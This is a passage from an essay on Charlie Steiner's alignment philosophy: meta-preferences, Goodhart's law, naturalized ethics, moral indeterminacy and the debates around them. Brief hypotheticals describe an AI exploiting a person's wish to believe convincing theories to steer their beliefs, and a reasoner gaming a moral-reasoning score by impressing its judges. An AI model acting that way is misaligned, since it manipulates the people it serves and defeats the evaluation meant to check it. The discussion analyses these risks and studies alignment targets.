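In *Conditional meta-preferences*, Armstrong mentions the wish to stop believing in a cause if putting it into practice leads to disasters. If a zealot holds this wish, even implicitly, an AI might have grounds for restraint. But other conditional wishes are dangerous to follow. If a person wants to believe any long theory that convinces them, an AI could use that wish to lead them to almost any belief. Armstrong would therefore count a conditional preference only if its condition could be met with a small amount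 of information that is unlikely to manipulate the person.

### Meta-preferences in *Reducing Goodhart*

Steiner's later sequence, *Reducing Goodhart*, uses meta-preferences differently. In a typical case of Goodhart's law, trainers rewarded dolphins for each piece of rubbish they brought from the pool, so the dolphins tore the rubbish into smaller pieces. It is clear what the trainers wanted. But Steiner thinks we can compare an AI's estimate of human values only with other reasonable models of the same people. He therefore restates the law to say that making the world extremely good according to one model of human values will often make it bad according to others.

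Meta-preferences, which here include people's views on how to settle conflicts between their desires, help determine what counts as a failure. Steiner imagines an AI that settles every close moral question by choosing whichever option produces more paperclips. Any single choice might be defensible, since the considerations were evenly balanced, but people would object to the way the AI chooses. In another example, Steiner likes both dancing and the taste of sugar, but it is obvious to him that he should not give up dancing to stay at home eating sugar.

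Steiner gives special importance to one meta-preference, a conservative wish to keep the world in conditions where different models of our preferences roughly agree. Suppose an AI has ten models of someone's taste in food. Nine rate a strange new meal 2 out of 10, and the last rates it 1,000 out of 10. All ten rate a familiar meal 8. An AI that simply averages the ratings would serve the strange meal, because its average is 101.8. Steiner would give pessimistic models more weight or penalize disagreement between models, and either method can favour the familiar meal.

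He argues that this caution would make no sense if one model were true and we didn't know which, because we should then average the models, weighted by their probabilities. That seems too strong, since someone who believes in a single true model might still suspect that a rating of 1,000 is an error. The caution is reasonable on either view, so it gives little support to his claim that there are no true values.

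In the comments on *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner wrote that he would not trust his own judgement in situations chosen because his judgements there are strange, and that a trustworthy AI would decline to enter such situations. A reader agreed about situations chosen in that way, but replied that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, because the future differs from the past and people want advanced AI to invent new technologies. In those cases, avoiding unfamiliar situations does not help the AI choose between its options.

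Steiner also asks whether existing approaches to AI safety let people express meta-preferences. If humans rate an AI's plans, the AI might learn to interpret people sensibly, or it might learn to produce acceptable plans without learning to reason the way people want. He thinks imitating human thought is better in this respect, though anyone who wants the AI to reason like a human "but a bit better" has to decide what "better" means, which is another meta-preference.

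The test is circular, because an AI has to model people to learn how they want to be modelled. Steiner finds this acceptable and holds that such wishes need no deep justification. But he recognizes that an AI with a bad model of people may take their reactions as confirmation that it is right, just as an AI with a good model would. The AI's final model depends on its starting point. He thinks some of this dependence is unavoidable, because designers must at least tell the AI to learn the values of humans and not, say, those of evolution.

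When the same reader asked how this compared with Armstrong's work, Steiner gave Armstrong most of the credit. He said three points were "all Stuart Armstrong ideas more than Charlie Steiner ideas": that human preferences are under-defined, that this explains a less obvious part of Goodhart's law, and that we can nevertheless pick something that seems good to us. The biggest contrast was that Steiner had, he believed, written the entire sequence without the word "utility". He was also less interested than Armstrong in building imperfect models of humans with existing tools, and more interested in new methods that would let an AI learn the whole structure of those models. The reader thought Armstrong insisted on a utility function because an agent that maximizes one has no reason to revise its values further. Steiner set no end point for that revision, and aimed only to "land somewhere in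 the fuzzy blob of values" that one could reasonably attribute to us.

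## Naturalized ethics and its constraints on value learning

Steiner believes that people's values could settle into any of several acceptable states, and that only human judgement makes these better than the unacceptable ones. Naturalized ethics, in this sense, treats ethics as something humans do within the physical world, by standards they already have, with no foundation outside them. He used the phrase in the title of a short post from July 2020, *Constraints from naturalized ethics*. The account below is based on his companion posts and forum comments.

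Steiner starts by observing that humans are, to all appearances, an evolved species on an unremarkable planet, and that evolution and culture explain why they talk about morality. He thinks a good account of moral language should allow that ordinary moral sentences can still be true, just as "In baseball, you're out after three strikes" is true even though people invented baseball.

### Two meanings of naturalism

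Steiner's naturalized ethics differs from what philosophers usually call "moral naturalism". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006), that term usually refers to a kind of moral realism, on which moral facts exist and are natural facts. The entry also describes a broader ambition, which the philosopher Simon Blackburn expressed as finding room for ethics within the "disenchanted, non-ethical order which we inhabit". Steiner shares that ambition. In 2022, he confirmed a commenter's guess that his views were close to those of Blackburn, who explains moral judgements through people's attitudes.

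Some philosophers have used nearly the same label for a similar position. Flanagan, Sarkissian and Wong (2016), in *Naturalizing Ethics*, treat normative ethics as part of human ecology and defend pluralistic relativism, roughly the view that several moralities can be adequate, but not all are.

The word "naturalized" also recalls W. V. Quine, who held that we identify and describe reality within science, not in some prior philosophy. Steiner shows little sign of having taken his ethics from Quine. In *Two Hot Takes about Quine* (2023), he criticizes Quine's *Word and Object* for assuming that babies learn language mainly from their parents' rewards, and for modelling thought as a series of sentences. He shares Quine's willingness to let science correct philosophy, and credits sixty years of neuroscience, psychology and computer science with philosophical progress. But the post is about language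 and thought, and Quine considered ethics weaker than science because we cannot test our ultimate ends empirically.

### Learning dispositions instead of rules

In *Value learning for moral essentialists*, from May 2019, Steiner addresses people who believe that goodness exists "out there" in the same way their shoes do. He compares this belief to the old idea that opium makes people drowsy because it contains an essence of sleepiness. He argues that such people can still support value learning. A person can learn that lithium is the third element from a trustworthy source, without doing the experiments. If humans have moral knowledge, an AI could learn it from them in the same way.

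Steiner argues that, to allow for moral progress, an AI should learn the intuitions and dispositions that lead people to make moral judgements. An AI that learned the accepted rules of the 1700s would have learned to tolerate slavery. Steiner suggests that an AI that had learned the underlying intuitions and dispositions might become an abolitionist if sent back to that time. This requirement rules out any design that ends with a fixed list of rules, however complete.

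His "might" matters because people with much the same dispositions also defended slavery. To side with the abolitionists, the AI would need to know which dispositions deserve more trust, and on Steiner's account it could learn this only from people's meta-preferences.

A commenter doubted that moral realists needed persuading, because they would probably favour value learning anyway. He said that anti-realists would expect the training data to matter a lot, while realists would expect an AI's values to converge whatever data it received, and so might design the system carelessly. Steiner admitted that he wasn't sure his imagined opponent existed, and that he had modelled this person mostly on the philosopher Robert Nozick.

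### What counts as better moral reasoning

People may also want an AI to reason about morality better than they do. In 2020, Steiner and Rohin Shah discussed what this could mean, in the comments on a podcast whose guests were Shah and another AI safety researcher, Buck Shlegeris.

Steiner thinks humans have no hidden true values, so he rejects the common-sense view that a superhuman moral reasoner follows such values more faithfully than humans do. He proposes judging a reasoner by the standards humans would use to recognize superhuman moral reasoning. People expect such reasoning to be careful, cosmopolitan and informed by experience, to help others, to lead to outcomes that ordinary people find pretty good, and to be free of what they consider bias. He suggests that a group of efficient imitations of humans could meet these standards by trying very hard to work out what the superhumanly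 moral course would be.

Improving moral reasoning then means taking a series of steps that people approve of according to their meta-preferences. Steiner contrasts this with "hooking up a better planner to a fixed utility function", which was roughly the design he once hoped for. He calls the question of how to take these steps completely unsolved.

Shah agreed with all this, but pointed out that it still needs an assumption to get from "is" to "ought", from how things are to what anyone should do. He offered a formal version. Let f be a function that takes a reasoner r and measures how good r is at moral reasoning by human standards. What f is, and what score it gives each reasoner, are facts about the world. Now select the reasoner with the highest score,

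r* = argmax f(r),

where argmax means "the r that makes f(r) largest". The assumption is that whatever r* claims we ought to do is what we ought to do. Nothing in the definition of f proves this.

On the podcast, Shlegeris said that a system could accurately predict what humans would say about "ought" questions. Shah then mentioned a simpler assumption, that we ought to do whatever humans say we ought to do, which would put those predictions to use. The two assumptions can give different results, since people may rate a reasoner highly and still disagree with some of its conclusions. Shah did not consider either assumption a reason for despair. We also cannot deduce that the sun will rise tomorrow without assuming that the future will resemble the past, and he was happy to build such an assumption into an AI.

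Steiner replied that he had misread what Shah said on the podcast. He still thought the gap between "is" and "ought" was an imperfect analogy, and doubted that a later draft of the assumption would still refer to "ought facts".

Shah seems right that an assumption remains. Steiner's own view also poses a problem for the formula, because human standards are part of a model of humans, and more than one f may fit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people score reasoners from 0 to 10 for careful thought and for good outcomes. Reasoner A gets 9 for care and 6 for outcomes, and reasoner B gets 6 and 8. If care has a weight of 0.5 and outcomes have the rest, A wins 7.5 to 7. If care has a weight of 0.3, B wins 7.4 to 6.9. The winner changes at a weight of 0.4, and people may have no settled opinion about whether the right weight is higher or lower. Selecting the highest scorer is also vulnerable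 to Goodhart's law, since a reasoner could score 10 on both counts by being good at impressing the judges.

### The dispute over a neutral procedure

The same disagreement matters more when a few people might build an AI that shapes everyone's future. In *Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future*, Nate Soares (2022) argues that such a group should prevent a catastrophe and then hand the larger questions to a healthy process that leaves room for moral growth. He wants the future to be "great on its own terms". We would consider it a tragedy if the Romans had locked in their morals 2,000 years ago, and Soares thinks locking in today's morals would be one too.

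He writes that if the group does its job correctly, it should not matter who its members are, because there should be a "path-independent attractor-well" that different groups would reach by different routes. He guesses that applying Yudkowsky's CEV to him alone would give the same or nearly the same result as applying it to all of humanity, perhaps because his extrapolated self would choose to run humanity's CEV.

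Steiner called this "literally false" in the comments, arguing that human values do not all fall into a single attractor upon reflection. A commenter who defended Soares asked whether Steiner meant that different people's extrapolated values would conflict. The commenter expected people to agree on the questions that matter most, such as whether slavery is wrong, and thought an AI could let each person choose on matters of taste, such as chocolate or vanilla ice cream. The commenter added that human brains are similar and that groups that still disagree can negotiate and trade. The commenter also argued that even a Catholic and a utilitarian might end up agreeing, because Catholicism is false and would not survive reflection.

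Steiner replied that he was thinking more of different ways to extrapolate the same person than of differences between people. He borrowed the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison of moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. The Red Line and the Green Line share a track as far as West Oakland, so until then passengers have no reason to ask which line they are following. After that, one goes to Richmond and the other to Warm Springs. Someone whose morality was "follow both lines" will dislike either destination. For example, theories that agree about most ordinary choices would disagree once technology made it easy to create people.

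People's values can be extrapolated beyond familiar situations in several ways, and Steiner holds that none is neutral. Choosing a procedure reflects the chooser's own values, because human meta-preferences are themselves preferences and we have no other standards to use. He considers this acceptable. Many versions of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) might be about equally good, as a favourite beef stew and a thirty-course modernist meal might be. Others would be bad, such as one that exposed simulated people to extreme stimuli and so led the AI to change the human condition in ways we wouldn't now endorse.

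The defender granted that no procedure is free of values, but thought it an open empirical question how many of the choices CEV requires would seem arbitrary to humans. The defender guessed that few or none would on high-stakes moral questions. The defender also read Soares's title as making a narrower point, that the people who run the AI should not leave *personal* fingerprints that favour their values over other people's.

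A procedure can treat people impartially without being neutral between ways of extrapolating them, just as a voting system can count every ballot equally even though someone had to choose that system over others. Steiner wants impartiality too, since he favours an AI that helps all people and responds to all their perspectives. But impartiality alone does not remove a risk he identifies, which is that whoever sets the standard for what counts as a human value may influence everything that follows. He imagines this power passing by accident to the online pieceworkers who label an AI's training data.

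### Chess and fish

The defender then compared moral talk to talk about chess. Two people can discuss the rules of chess while holding different beliefs about them, and much human moral talk may likewise be about one logical object, "the rules of the logical game Morality", which people could be mistaken or uncertain about. LessWrong's *Metaethics* attributes a similar position to Yudkowsky. He thinks a person's moral thinking is at least potentially about a subject that axioms could specify, so moral claims can be true or false, although not every possible mind would find those truths compelling.

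Steiner accepted the account of chess but denied that it fits morality. He used the example of being unsure whether he cares about the suffering of fish:

| | Rules of chess | Suffering of fish |
|---|---|---|
| Is it worth gathering information? | Yes, for example by reading a book or asking a friend | Yes, by learning more about fish |
| Would all the available information settle the matter? | Yes | Not entirely |
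| Do probabilities and Bayesian updating apply? | Yes | Yes |
| Should one average over the remaining possibilities? | Yes, weighted by probability | Not necessarily |

Steiner attributes part of the uncertainty about fish to self-modelling, because several models can fit the same person and may differ about fish. This is moral indeterminacy, where even all the facts about humans don't determine a single answer to a moral question. He asked in the title of an October 2019 post whether we can make peace with this indeterminacy, and his 2022 comments suggest he thinks we can.

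The last row of the table affects how engineers would design an AI. If I am 70% sure that a chess move is legal, and it gains 10 points if legal and loses 5 if not, its expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5. Dewey's early value learner does the same with utility functions, calculating an expected value over all the candidates. Steiner's conservative meta-preference leads him to reject this averaging for the moral uncertainty that remains after all the evidence is in. Indeterminacy alone does not rule it out, because if there is no fact about how to combine the models, averaging them is one permissible method among others.

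Others have reached similar conclusions about indeterminacy. In *Arguments for moral indefinability*, Richard Ngo argues that we should not expect principles based on our intuitions to give consistent answers to very novel problems. Adjusting the principles to handle larger stakes or more extreme trade-offs may make them conflict with intuitions that work well in ordinary life. *I’m an anti-realist because I think morality is underdetermined* predicts that experts would agree on some self-evident principles but would not converge on the rest, even if they could consult a superintelligent oracle. It also accepts that some moral facts exist in a weak sense, so the label "anti-realist" matters less than the prediction.

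### Does realism make a difference?

Another commenter, who had studied metaethics, asked what evidence Steiner had for rejecting moral realism so confidently. Some realists also think that "good", like "healthy", depends on the kind of creature, but believe that something like ordinary science can discover what is good for humans. In their view, human values have a basin of attraction that a neutral process can find, although the basin may contain many equally worthwhile lives.

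The commenter's main example was the philosopher Richard Boyd, who compares being good to being a tiger. Tigers share a cluster of traits, such as stripes, four legs, retractable claws and a diet of meat, and zoologists learned more about the cluster by examining more tigers. Boyd thinks a similar cluster of natural properties governs how people use the word "good". Preferences and cultural codes help hold this cluster together, but they rarely settle what counts as good.

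Steiner replied that Boyd and Blackburn both point to patterns in the world, and that whether to call them real is a murky question. He thought the useful disagreements were about questions such as how far simple intuitions should overrule complicated ones. The commenter disagreed because the two philosophers choose different patterns. Blackburn looks to people's attitudes, while Boyd also considers their behaviour, bodies and environment.

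The commenter's reply is convincing, and the difference between Blackburn's and Boyd's views would affect what an AI does. An AI that followed Blackburn would investigate what people care about and how their attitudes change as they learn more. One that followed Boyd would also investigate what makes human lives and communities flourish, and might conclude that most people's considered preferences were wrong. Steiner would have to ask whether people want an AI to overrule them for that reason.

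*Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* separates the question of whether human values would converge from the question of whether moral realism is true. A realist and an anti-realist could agree that all humans would converge on the same ideals after a certain kind of reflection, and disagree only about whether those ideals are really true. They could also agree that human values will never converge, while the realist holds that one set is true anyway. Researchers could therefore test hypotheses about moral reasoning and convergence without first settling the dispute about realism. Such tests bear directly on the argument between Steiner and Soares's defender, because neither had experimental evidence about how people's values change under long reflection.

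### Circularity and confidence

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who also works on AI risk, examined a closely related family of views in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). These views hold that a person should value what an idealized version of them would value. Two of the difficulties are circularity and indeterminacy. Someone has to choose the idealization, and if the idealized person is supposed to choose it, we need an idealization before we can ask them.

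Suppose one procedure gives our smoker a year alone to reflect, and another gives him a year of discussion with his family. After either year, he might be convinced that it was the right way to decide. If so, we can't choose between the procedures by asking which one he would endorse on reflection, because he would endorse whichever one he had gone through.

This is a serious objection to anyone who expects idealization to reveal a unique set of values. Steiner doesn't, and he accepts that people must use their present standards to judge procedures for improving those standards. But the smoker's present standards may not favour either year, and an AI still has to do something about his cigarettes. Steiner writes that there are lots of choices we "have to / get to make". A single smoker can make this choice himself, but the billions of people an AI serves have no agreed way to make it.

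Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI and philosophy, raised a different concern in *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* (2025). The title adapts an old rule in cryptography against inventing your own cipher, which exists because people easily miss flaws in their own designs. Dai warns against building a powerful AI system on a theory of ethics that its designers happen to find convincing.

This warning applies to Steiner. When a commenter who had studied metaethics advised him to be less certain and defer more to philosophers, he answered that the average philosopher had "completely dropped the ball" on how we come to know about morality. He added, half joking, that philosophers on average think so too, so he was only deferring to them. The commenter did not see how this justified disregarding philosophers' views on metaethics.

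Some of Steiner's constraints would be sensible even if he were wrong and moral truths existed. If humans can discover such truths, an AI that learned the dispositions behind human moral judgement could plausibly discover them too. His treatment of leftover uncertainty is riskier. If there is a correct answer about fish that nobody has found, an AI built on his view might conclude too early that only a choice remains, and stop looking. An AI built on the chess comparison could make the opposite mistake by searching forever for an answer that doesn't exist. Designers who take Dai's warning seriously would want the AI to keep both possibilities open and avoid irreversible choices in the meantime, which Steiner's conservatism also favours.

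### Recent alternatives

Some newer proposals avoid appealing to moral truths but seek a firmer target than Steiner does. Dearnaley (2025) notes in *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* that an AI needs a definition of "human values" before it can converge on them. As an alternative to CEV, he proposes the shared, evolved mental machinery that underlies each person's moral intuitions, together with more basic human likings, such as for parks, seashores and temperatures around 75°F.

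This would give scientists something definite to study. But a commenter objected that many of these likings are aesthetic and can be satisfied without public policy, and that shared genes can produce different moral types just as they produce different blood types. Steiner's argument raises a further problem, because people often want to resist evolved tendencies, such as favouring their own group over strangers. Describing how these tendencies work does not determine when an AI should help people resist them.

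*Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026) proposes an AI that leaves more moral questions open. The AI must respect a set of constraints, called its constitution, and stays as uncertain as possible about every moral question they don't settle. A controller keeps it within the constitution despite moral drift and attempts to manipulate it. The paper describes a trade-off between fidelity to given values, the capacity to change them, and uncertainty.

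Maximum uncertainty depends on how someone divides up the possibilities, so it is no exception to Steiner's claim that no neutral procedure exists. Suppose the constraints leave open whether the suffering of fish matters not at all, somewhat or fully. If the AI spreads its belief evenly, each option gets a probability of one third, and the probability that fish suffering matters is two thirds. If a designer splits "somewhat" into "a little" and "a lot", each of the four options gets a quarter, and the probability that fish suffering matters rises to three quarters without any new evidence about fish.
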